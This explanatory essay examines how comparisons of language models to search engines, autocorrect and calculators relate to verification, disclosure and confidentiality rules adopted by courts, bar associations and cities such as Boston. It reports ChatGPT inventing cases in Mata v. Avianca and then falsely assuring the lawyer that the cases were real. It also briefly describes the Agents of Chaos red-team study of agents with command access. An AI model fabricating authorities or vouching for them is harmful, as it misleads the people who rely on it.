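# How lay metaphors for language models shape the controls organizations choose

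## Language models, metaphors and organizational controls

Organizations explain language models by comparing them to search engines, interns and autocorrect. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text, and increasingly take actions, in response to instructions. Each comparison gives a manager a different reason to check a draft. A search engine may have turned up an old or bad page, an intern may have misunderstood the assignment, and autocorrect inserts a likely word whether or not it is right. Lawyers' professional bodies, courts, city governments and companies make these comparisons in the same documents that set rules for using the programs, often within a few lines of the rules.

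An organization may sometimes adopt a rule because of the comparison it uses for language models. It can also choose the rule on other grounds and add the comparison to explain it, or start with a rule that predates the technology and look for a comparison that makes it fit. Telling these cases apart requires a rough idea of what a language model does and a standard for what counts as evidence.

### How a language model produces text

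The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and then use it to pre-train the model. The model is a network of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called "weights". At each point in a passage, the model computes how probable every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) is. Where the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. After weeks or months of this, the developers have a "base model", which can continue almost any text plausibly.

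To write, the model uses the same calculation to compute probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. No step in this loop looks anything up, and the same procedure produces both correct and invented dates.

Post-training turns the base model into something that answers questions. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that human raters prefer and, in subjects like mathematics and programming, reward answers they can verify. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Writing out the steps removes some errors that look baffling from the outside. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.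 A related model that spells the word out first reliably answers 1.

### Why models hallucinate

A hallucination is false or invented content that a language model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace it to both stages of training. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. No pattern in the language makes one birthday more likely than another, so a model can only get such a fact right if the training text contained it, preferably many times, as with Einstein's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. The proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. Apart from corrections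 that are usually small, a model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting, so it will also make errors in writing where no pattern distinguishes true statements from false ones.

Post-training only partly fixes this, because developers tune their models to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters, too, often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn the higher reward.

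Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input; if that is correct, the practical aim is management and disclosure. Kalai and colleagues reply to such arguments that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because under the proof's definition any mismatch with the truth is a failure, including declining to answer. An organization should focus on checking outputs if hallucination is unavoidable, but if a model can abstain, the organization can also ask its supplier for one that abstains more.

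Some of the best-known failures of language models have become less common. In 2023, two researchers found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent citations, though some still do. Hallucinations in niche subjects have weakened but not disappeared.

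A reviewer also can't learn from a single error rate how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines the other five has an error rate of 15% but a hallucination rate of 75%. Wrong answers are harder for readers to notice than refusals because they look just like right ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people trust incorrect output because it is fluent and confident.

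### What search, memory and action add

The model is only one part of what people use. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. A metaphor that fits the model may fit the product badly, and vice versa.

With web search, the product fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, which helps. Hacks/Hackers reports in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025) that even the best models got about one answer in three wrong on a broad test of factual accuracy that Google published in December 2025, and that search tools improved the results. But search does not turn the model into an index of true statements. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about fakes and false claims then circulating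 online, and got misinformation from them both before and after it published its corrections.

Stored memory carries material from earlier conversations into later ones, where it shapes answers, sometimes in ways nobody asked for. AIhub (2026) reports that after exposure to 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, the model Grok-4 changed the stance of its answers to political questions more than a quarter of the time. Memory also retains users' input after a conversation ends, which is a problem for anyone who has promised a client confidentiality.

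The ability to act makes the largest difference. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions as well as writing text to carry out tasks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira et al. gave six agents email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted power to run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty researchers made friendly and hostile requests of the agents, and the team counted ten vulnerabilities. Errors can also build up over the course of a task. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal agents, treats hallucination as something that happens over a series of steps, and includes cases where an agent forgets or misremembers earlier steps. Checking only the final draft will not catch actions the agent took earlier, such as sending an email.

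### Metaphors, mental models and controls

From here on, "lay metaphor" means a comparison with something familiar that tells a non-specialist what a language model is or how to treat it. The term includes explicit analogies. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI grants that metaphor and analogy are strictly different but uses the words more or less interchangeably, since people seem to process both in similar ways. He collected 55 comparisons for AI and noted what each emphasizes to policymakers. "Autocomplete on steroids" emphasizes mimicry and fundamental limits, "tool" emphasizes reliability and engineering, and "agent" emphasizes the problems of delegating work to something that responds to goals and incentives.

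A metaphor can lead someone to rely on a property the technology lacks. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and ended up citing decisions that did not exist. Maas holds that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is too generous for metaphors about language models, and Maas himself lists as a risk that an analogy may credit a technology with characteristics it does not have.

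One way to avoid metaphors is to describe a system by its proven capabilities, in terms that invite no further guesses about its nature, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. This is good advice but hard to follow, because the technical vocabulary is full of borrowed words such as "memory" and "neuron". "Hallucination" is another, and Kalai and colleagues note that it differs fundamentally from the human experience it is named after.

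A metaphor in a text does not necessarily show how people think about a system. A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is and how it will behave, and researchers sometimes study it by asking people for their own metaphors, as in *From tools to thieves* (2025). A technological frame is the set of assumptions about a technology that a group within an organization shares. A firm's lawyers may regard a chatbot as a likely source of leaks while its sales staff regard it as a quick colleague. If the lawyers write the policy, the sales staff must then apply rules written by people who see the chatbot differently.

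A control is a rule or routine by which an organization limits or checks the use of a language model. Many controls appear in guidance, meaning a document, binding or advisory, that tells members of a profession or staff how they may use the models. Staff training is one common control. The others that matter most here are these:

| Control | What it asks for | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
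| Verification | Staff check output against an independent, authoritative source | Hallucinated facts and citations |
| Disclosure | Staff tell a client, court or reader that they used a model | Trust from people who cannot see how the text came about |
| Consent | Staff get agreement from the client or other affected person first | Use that the person would have refused |
| Confidentiality limits | Staff keep certain information out of their prompts | Leaks through storage, memory or further training |
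| Access limits | The organization restricts who may use a product, or which files and tools an agent can reach | Unwanted actions and exposed data |
| Named responsibility | An identified person answers for the result | Errors that nobody owns |
| Ban | Staff do not use a product, or not for a given task | Risks the organization cannot or will not manage |

Metaphors can influence some of these controls more than others. An employer can hold a named person responsible whatever metaphor it uses for the model. Verification depends more on the metaphor. Someone who thinks of the model as a search engine will open the sources, while someone who thinks of it as an intern may check for poor judgment and assume that the sources exist. Someone who thinks of it as autocorrect is unlikely to consider access limits, because autocorrect doesn't open files or send email.

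Legal responsibility can depend on a comparison when the law already sorts things into categories. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that their users supply. Maas points out that if courts liken chatbots to search engines, the companies behind them may get some of that protection, but if courts treat chatbots as "information content providers", the companies are liable for what the chatbots produce. Congress wrote both categories long before these chatbots existed.

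### Four grades of evidence

Documents that contain both a metaphor and a control are easy to find, but they are limited evidence that the metaphor shaped the control. It helps to grade the link between the two by the strength of the evidence for it.

**Grade 1** evidence is a single document that contains both the comparison and the rule. This shows that the drafters thought the two were compatible, but it doesn't show which came first. A committee may have copied the rule from an older handbook and added the comparison later to make the text readable. If the same pairing appears in many documents whose drafters did not copy from each other, there is at least a pattern to explain.

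**At grade 2, the document derives the control from the comparison.** The drafters argue that staff must treat a model in a certain way because it is like some familiar thing. The comparison is a stated reason for the rule, but the rule might have been the same without it. Kalai and colleagues provide a good example, although their proposal concerns tests for models, not rules for staff. They liken a language model to a student bluffing in an exam and propose a remedy that some real exams use, deducting marks for wrong answers. (If the instructions are to answer only when more than 90% confident, a mistake loses nine points and "I don't know" loses none.) The remedy seems to come from exams, but their proof that ordinary marking rewards guessing does not depend on the comparison, and the remedy would stand without it.

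Legal documents at this grade warrant extra suspicion. Maas observes that lawyers tend to favor analogies that extend existing law to a new technology, partly because this takes less effort than making new law and avoids reopening old disputes. A drafter who already wants a particular rule to apply can usually find an analogy that supports it.

**Grade 3 evidence shows the control changing when the metaphor changes.** An authority may replace its metaphor and its rule together, or two similar bodies may start from different metaphors and arrive at different rules. Such comparisons can also count against a metaphor's influence, since a rule that stays the same when the metaphor changes probably didn't depend on it. The weakness of this evidence is that other things change at the same time. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models, and most had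 either stopped holding or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. An authority that rewrote its guidance between 2023 and 2026 was therefore dealing with different models, and may also have been responding to a court case. Dated drafts help because they can show whether the rule changed before the metaphor did, in which case the new metaphor can't have caused the change.

**Grade 4 evidence comes from experiments that vary only the comparison.** Researchers give people the same material under randomly assigned descriptions. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), for example, describes an assistant as an "AI tool", a human employee or an "AI employee". A difference between the groups is then a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by a change of description while the facts stay the same. This grade is the strongest of the four on cause, but the furthest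 from how organizations make rules. Participants work alone on a short task, whereas a bar association may spend months on its guidance, with older rules to respect and members who object. A word that makes one person read less carefully would not necessarily lead a committee to write a different policy. Asking participants which rules they would want for their own firm comes closer to how organizations decide, though participants will not have to pay for those rules or defend them to a client.

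## The search engine: invented cases and the duty to check

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practiced only in state courts. Avianca moved the case to federal court under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, and then asked the judge to dismiss it as filed too late. Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year deadline for suing. He needed federal decisions to support that argument, but his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to them. The firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big commercial databases of US law.

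Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He said under oath that he "falsely assumed" it "was like a super search engine", according to Judge Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (June 22, 2023). The opinion uses the chat log to reconstruct the session. Schwartz first told the program to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it produced general remarks about the treaty but no cases. When he then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", it produced cases with courts and page references. Six of the decisions he cited did not exist.

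The invented case Schwartz relied on most, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, has a page reference that belongs to a different case. The opinion begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then turns to a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". But Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote his argument, and they looked authentic to him.

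Schwartz tried to look up *Varghese* and couldn't find it, though the testimony leaves open whether he tried before the first filing or only before a later one. A person who knew that ChatGPT composes text would have taken this as a strong sign that the case was invented. Schwartz testified that he thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. A search engine can only return something that exists, so he blamed the lookup instead of doubting the case. By his own account, when he finally suspected ChatGPT, he thought the flaw was in its "search aspects".

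Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. This answer came from the same process that had produced the case, so it could not serve as a check. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May 2023 he implied that the chatbot had reassured him before he relied on the cases. In June he swore that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

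Schwartz's testimony that he thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine" calls for some caution, because an honest misunderstanding was his best defense. Castel did not dispute that Schwartz began with this belief, but rejected as "highly dubious" the claim that he still held it in May, long after Avianca's lawyers had reported that they could not find the cases.

The penalty had more to do with the cover-up than with the search-engine metaphor. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the first filing without reading a single case in it. When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts of the invented cases attached. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. He fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to every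 judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. The rule is much older than ChatGPT and would have applied even if ChatGPT had been the search engine Schwartz took it for, since a lawyer who finds a case with a search engine still has to read it. Schwartz's duty to check the cases therefore didn't depend on the metaphor, though the metaphor helps explain why he failed to check them.

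At the end of 2023, Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer, admitted that he had unknowingly given his own lawyer invented citations from Google Bard, which he had believed was "a supercharged search engine". *Attorneys’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Client Matters*, the D.C. Bar's Ethics Opinion 388, retells the episode. Cohen's phrase is very close to Schwartz's and came soon after Schwartz's famous case, so he may have borrowed it. Cohen also said that he had trusted his lawyer to vet the citations, but the lawyer passed them on unchecked. LoDuca had similarly trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. A better understanding of chatbots would have helped Schwartz and Cohen, but LoDuca and Cohen's lawyer, who signed the filings, went wrong by trusting the person who gave them the citations.

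### From "not a search engine" to a legal database

After the publicity about *Mata*, several judges issued orders on the use of AI. Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas issued one of the first. He required every lawyer to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted, "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". He would strike the filings of lawyers who did not submit the certificate, but anyone who believed a program was accurate enough for legal briefs could ask for permission to use it.

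In his reasons, Starr compared the programs with lawyers and did not mention search engines. He wrote that the programs "make stuff up" and have sworn no oath, whereas attorneys swear to set aside their biases and uphold the law. This comparison led him to the same legal databases that the D.C. Bar later recommended for a different reason.

The Bar told lawyers in 2024 that generative AI products are "not search engines that accurately report hits on existing data". It distinguished a database from what it called a "dataset". Westlaw's database holds published decisions, and its owners keep adding new ones. A dataset is the text a program has learned from, which may be old or have gaps. The Bar saw a more basic problem in the fact that the program writes new text resembling the dataset instead of reporting what the dataset contains. The program can produce a plausible citation after learning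 only the format and, for a divorce case, perhaps that the two parties often share a surname. The Bar concluded that general-purpose chatbots could not replace Westlaw or LexisNexis, and that a lawyer who used a chatbot still had to look up each case in a traditional cite check.

This is grade 2 evidence, because the Bar gives the failed comparison as a reason for the control. The Bar's account of *Mata* is less convincing, because Schwartz did run part of the cite check that the Bar supposed he would have run if he had known about hallucinations. He confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, failed to find *Varghese*, and explained the failure away. The warning may therefore be most useful after the check, when a lawyer has to decide what a missing case means.

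To show that ChatGPT had no database, the Bar also made the odd choice of quoting ChatGPT's own answer, from October 2023, to a question about itself. The answer was correct for the free version at the time, but the Bar was relying on what the chatbot said about its sources, as Schwartz had.

For judges in England and Wales, the equivalent document is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025). It similarly warns that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases" and that their output is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. Judges may use a chatbot to recall material they "would recognise as correct", but the guidance considers chatbots a poor way to find new information that judges cannot verify. Even familiar material needs a final check against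 "maintained authoritative legal sources". Maintained sources matter partly because, as the guidance warns, chatbots often draw heavily on American and historic law.

This advice is more useful than a general instruction to check everything, because it tells readers where the danger is greatest. By his lawyers' account, Schwartz was completely unfamiliar with the bankruptcy question he was researching. He could not have recognized a wrong answer, so he depended entirely on the lookup.

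The English judiciary treats a chatbot's answers with the caution due to "any other information available on the internet". In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that a lawyer's responsibility for AI research is "no different" from responsibility for the results of an internet search. Lawyers in London must therefore check a chatbot's answers because using it is like searching the internet, which is the opposite of the reason given in Washington, that ChatGPT is not like a search engine.

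The two bodies mean different things by searching. The D.C. Bar was thinking of a tool like Westlaw, where every result is a real decision and the owners keep the collection up to date. The English judges were thinking of the open web, where anyone can publish anything. Both comparisons are reasonable, because a chatbot is less reliable than Westlaw and needs at least as much checking as the web. But it is hard to argue that either one produced the duty to verify, since opposite comparisons accompany the same duty and Starr based it on the lawyer's oath. All three authorities were dealing with lawyers who were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the comparisons helped explain why a chatbot could not do the checking for them.

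### Chatbots that do search

The D.C. Bar wrote that the information available to a product "is confined to the dataset" it learned from. That is no longer true of the many chatbots that fetch web pages before they answer. The Bar acknowledged at the start of its opinion that later products might resolve some of its concerns.

Legal research companies applied the same method, known as retrieval-augmented generation, to their own databases. This gives the model real decisions to draw on, which removes the main cause of the invented cases in *Mata*. The software may still retrieve the wrong decision, or the model may misread the right one or add something that isn't in it.

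UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) puts the hallucination rate of such systems at 17% to 33%. The figures come from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, so they describe products at least a year older than those now on sale and probably overstate the current problem. The D.C. Bar quoted a much higher rate from early 2024, when Stanford researchers found that models hallucinated at least 75% of the time on questions about a court's core ruling. That study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, general-purpose models that are now of only historical interest. Because the two studies tested different kinds of product, the gap between their results does not measure how much retrieval helps.

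A criminal case from 2026 is a harder test of the warning. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy over something he allegedly did when he was 11. His solicitors asked for a review, and in April a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. Her written record cited *R v J*, a 2024 appeal decision that does not exist, three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled on October 29 that the mistake made no difference to the outcome. The *Guardian* said it understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search.

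If so, telling this prosecutor that chatbots are not search engines would not have helped, because she was using a search engine that showed generated text along with its results. The English version of the warning does cover her case, because it tells readers where to confirm the law, whatever kind of program produced the answer. The CPS seems to have reached the same conclusion. After the error, it reminded staff to cite case law only from reliable legal sources, as the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес reported in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) ("A precedent that does not exist").

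In an earlier extradition appeal, the CPS also admitted putting hallucinated cases before the High Court. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes the CPS's explanation that AI may have been the immediate source but "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify". An organization that blames human failure to verify will try to fix the problem with checks, whatever it compares the software to.

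Courts are recording many more of these incidents. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By June 4, 2026, it held 1,545 cases (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's count for the United Kingdom reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases on October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

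These counts can't be converted to an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Charlotin includes some cases in which a party alleged AI use but no one confirmed it, and leaves out fake citations with other causes. Many lower-court judgments in Britain are never published, so Lee's total is probably too low. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, but its total includes other kinds of misuse. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one case in which a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

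The rise seems at odds with Queen and Zou's finding that recent models rarely invent citations. The most likely explanation is that far more people now use the models, including older or free versions, and that judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases. A low error rate still produces many errors if enough people use the product. It may also make it harder to keep checking, since someone who has found nothing wrong in fifty citations has less reason to check the next one.

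The warning is still right that a model writes the final answer, even when a search came first. A link to a real decision shows that the decision exists, but not that it supports the sentence it is attached to. ChatGPT made this kind of error in *Mata* as well. Some of the decisions cited inside *Varghese* are real and have correct page references, but they do not contain the words quoted from them. A quick lookup will not catch such an error, and a lawyer will find it only by reading the case. Florida's courts have adopted a rule that covers both kinds of error. UNC Law Library reports that filers there must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That requirement would apply equally to citations from a chatbot, a search engine or an old textbook.

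The search comparison works best where the organization controls what the program can search. Boston offers "AI search" on the 60 most visited pages of its website. The tool uses Google's Gemini to summarize several of the city's own pages, so its source is the authority on the subject. The City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that, as of December 2025, 34.3% of the feedback on AI search was positive, compared with 10.9% for the traditional search. The feedback shows that residents like getting a direct answer, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, since someone given the wrong trash collection date will be satisfied until they learn it was wrong.

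Boston's controls are lighter than those for lawyers. The city limits the sources, puts feedback buttons under each answer and warns that the search "can occasionally provide unexpected results", which is a mild way to describe wrong answers. It does not tell residents to check the answer against the original page. This is probably reasonable for opening hours, because errors do little harm and most people would not check anyway, but it is less reasonable for a question about a legal deadline.

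### ChatGPT as a search engine in European law

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). They had argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would qualify once it could reach the web. Its search function now has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The decision came later than planned. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*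 (Agence Europe, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament in writing in February that the Commission aimed to finish the procedure by the end of March.

The Commission and the D.C. Bar gave opposite answers about ChatGPT, and both had good grounds. The Bar, writing about a version that could not search, asked how ChatGPT produces its text, while the Commission asked what service it offers to the public.

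Here the classification does determine the controls, because the law attaches duties to the category. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and users' health, among other things. It must also submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a repository of the advertisements it shows. These duties fall on the supplier and concern harm to society at large. None requires anyone to confirm that a court case exists, so a European lawyer who uses ChatGPT to search has as much checking to do as before.

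The choice of category also affects who is liable for errors, and the effect varies by legal system. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the other label, "platform", would have given OpenAI the legal protection for companies that host other people's content. In the United States, likeness to a search engine might itself provide such protection, as the discussion of Section 230 showed.

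It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the label covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", because many conversations involve no search. The Next Web interprets the decision as covering only the part that retrieves information, not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it may reach further. They note that the decision does not appear to separate the functions, and that the law requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. If they are right, the EU could use the search engine category to examine answers that the model writes without searching.

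## Autocomplete and the stochastic parrot: models as text predictors

Comparing a chatbot to a search engine is a claim about where its answers come from, while a second group of comparisons describes how it writes, by guessing likely words as a phone does when it completes or corrects a message. The guidance for English judges describes chatbot output as the most likely combination of words. In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, the city of Boston put such a comparison near the top of its rules for staff.

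### Boston's guidelines of May 2023

In *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023), Santiago Garces, Boston's chief information officer, encouraged staff to try the tools while telling them that the tools are "not actual intelligence in the human sense" but models that predict what text or video would satisfy a prompt. The guidelines covered every city department except the public schools. Route Fifty's *Boston looks to boost employee productivity with generative AI guidance* (2023) counted Boston among the first US cities to issue such guidance.

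Garces then argued that generative AI is a tool and that "we are responsible for the outcomes of our tools". If autocorrect changes a word and alters the meaning of a message, the person who wrote the message is still responsible for it. The argument depends on the general claim about tools, which autocorrect makes feel obvious because nearly everyone has had to apologize for sending a message with a wrong word in it.

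The comparison is less accurate about the work of checking. Someone who sends an autocorrected message knows what they meant to write, so they can spot the wrong word by rereading. An employee who asks ChatGPT for a memo about a housing program may have known nothing about the program beforehand, and could reread the memo ten times without noticing a false figure. Garces did ask for more than rereading, but for a reason that has nothing to do with autocorrect. The same is true of most of his rules:

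| What staff must do | Reason Garces gives | Does the autocorrect comparison support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the text | People are responsible for their tools | Yes |
| Fact-check and review all AI content | It may be inaccurate, outdated or made up | Partly: it supports rereading, but not independent research |
| Disclose the use of AI, with the model and version | Openness builds trust and may help others catch errors | No |
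| Keep sensitive or private information out of prompts | The companies behind the tools may use the prompts | No |
| Read the whole document before basing a decision on a summary | The summary may omit or misstate something | No |
| Ask a proficient speaker to check text in a language they don't know | Accuracy and bias still need checking | No |

The comparison even weakens the case for the disclosure rule. Garces wanted a footer on any text that AI had helped to write, however little, and his sample credit line names both ChatGPT 3.5 and the employee who edited its draft. Since nobody adds a footer about autocorrect, an employee who took the comparison literally would find the rule absurd, which may be why Garces justified it separately. For private information, he used a different comparison, advising staff to leave out of a prompt anything they wouldn't put in a public place.

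Garces's description of the models as predictors influenced the detailed advice more than the comparison to autocorrect did. A program that predicts likely text tends to reproduce whatever is common in the text it learned from. Garces warned that summaries may therefore favor the most frequent language, and suggested asking the model to include the perspectives of marginalized groups or, better, talking to people from those groups. He also warned that a model might begin a letter with "Dear Sir/Ma'am", a common greeting that leaves out non-binary people, and proposed "Dear neighbor" instead. Here the control follows from an account of how the program works, so it is grade 2 evidence, but for the influence of a plain description of the mechanism rather than a metaphor.

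Other rules come from ordinary practice or from criticism of another institution. The ban on putting passwords in prompts extends a standard rule of software development. Garces told staff not to use AI for messages on sensitive topics because another institution had drawn criticism for using it to write a press release about a shooting.

Garces's later remarks suggest that the city settled on responsibility first and found comparisons for it afterward. Gross (2025), in *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers*, quotes him saying that the city wanted to address the technology's particular risks without adding anything that "might conflict with existing regulations". InnovateUS's *Public service professionals learn how to write generative AI use policy* reports that, at a training session for public servants, he compared generative AI to a spreadsheet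 or spellcheck and drew the same lesson, that the people behind the tools must be accountable. This lesson can't depend on the idea that a language model is a predictor, because a spreadsheet doesn't predict anything.

Other governments adopted the same rules with less explanation. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* makes users responsible for their own actions "as with all digital systems". The top three rules in San Francisco Digital Services' *AI Guidelines* are the same as Boston's three main rules, in the same order. Users must check facts, disclose the use of AI and keep sensitive information out of public tools. The only reason in the list is practical, that the companies and sometimes the public can see what users enter.

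### How the autocorrect passage spread

In October 2023 the National League of Cities, an association of US city governments, compared the policies of Boston, San Jose, Seattle and Tempe for other cities considering their own. *The Ethics and Governance of Generative AI* (Jordan, Pine and Geraghty, 2023) reprints Garces's whole passage about tools and autocorrect under its advice to set up ways of governing AI.

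Jordan and colleagues make their own argument for accountability on different grounds, writing that generative AI "can produce content autonomously, making accountability essential". Garces also holds employees responsible for the result, but because the program is only a tool, like autocorrect, whereas Jordan and colleagues argue that someone must be responsible because the program can work by itself.

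The passage also gives a city little help in choosing among the controls that Jordan and colleagues describe, because a city that accepted everything in it about autocorrect could still adopt any of them. Boston invited its staff to share their experiences. San Jose had employees record their use of generative AI on a form, and required its privacy office to assess every algorithmic system. Seattle sent all software, including free products, through its purchasing process.

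Others have also repeated Boston's rules without the comparison. A slide in MMA's *Using Generative AI to Build Better Communities* (2024), a workshop for Massachusetts towns and cities, presents Boston's guidelines as three short instructions: check the content, disclose the AI, and keep private information out of prompts. Reprints like these show that other officials found the wording useful, but they are not independent evidence that the comparison leads to the rules, because they all go back to the same document.

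### What Boston changed

Boston has since replaced the guidelines with a policy, and the current version, dated March 6, 2026, no longer includes the autocorrect passage. The city now contrasts generative AI with a calculator, which gives a predictable answer to a clear input. It calls generative AI tools "probabilistic" and says they often produce unpredictable content, which can lead to errors and hallucinations.

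The new comparison blurs the difference between unpredictable answers and wrong ones. A model that always picked the most probable token would give much the same answer every time, but if it invented a birthday, it would repeat that false birthday. Still, the comparison prepares staff better than autocorrect did for a document that looks finished but contains a false statement.

The rule that employees are responsible for their work and its effects on residents has hardly changed since 2023, although Garces once likened the technology to a spreadsheet and his city now stresses that it is unlike a calculator. This is grade 3 evidence that the rule never depended on the comparison.

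Several other controls did change:

- **Private data.** Staff may now enter any kind of data into tools that the city has developed itself. They may use outside products that the city has approved for data of low or medium sensitivity, and may not use any other product for city work.
- **Training.** Employees must complete a course before they get access to the city's tools.
- **Banned uses.** Staff may not use generative AI to decide who is eligible for a service, to evaluate job candidates or to impersonate someone without consent. They need permission from the city's language-access team before using it to translate vital documents.
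- **Meeting notes.** Everyone present must consent before staff use a city tool to take or summarize notes.
- **Disclosure.** The policy contains no general duty to disclose the use of AI, though it refers staff to separate use-case guidelines that may still recommend it.

New products and contracts explain the change in the guidance on private data better than the new comparison does. In 2023 Garces told staff with sensitive material to contact his department for help getting secure access. By 2026 the city had its own tools and supplier contracts that set minimum standards for privacy and security, so it no longer needed to keep such material out of every prompt.

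Boston required disclosure when it compared the technology to autocorrect, then removed both the comparison and the general disclosure rule from the main text. The metaphor would lead one to expect the reverse, since nobody discloses using autocorrect.

By then the city had also surveyed its employees, in spring 2025, and more than a fifth of those eligible answered. The City of Boston reports that about six in ten respondents had tried generative AI and a quarter used it at work every week. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, at 68.5%, followed by security at 57.6%. The city says it used what it had learned since 2023 to develop the policy, but the order of events is unclear. The policy's version history dates the complete rewrite to January 28, 2025, before the survey, but Gross reported in August 2025 that Garces's team was still looking to update the old guidelines. The year in the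 version history may be a typo for 2026.

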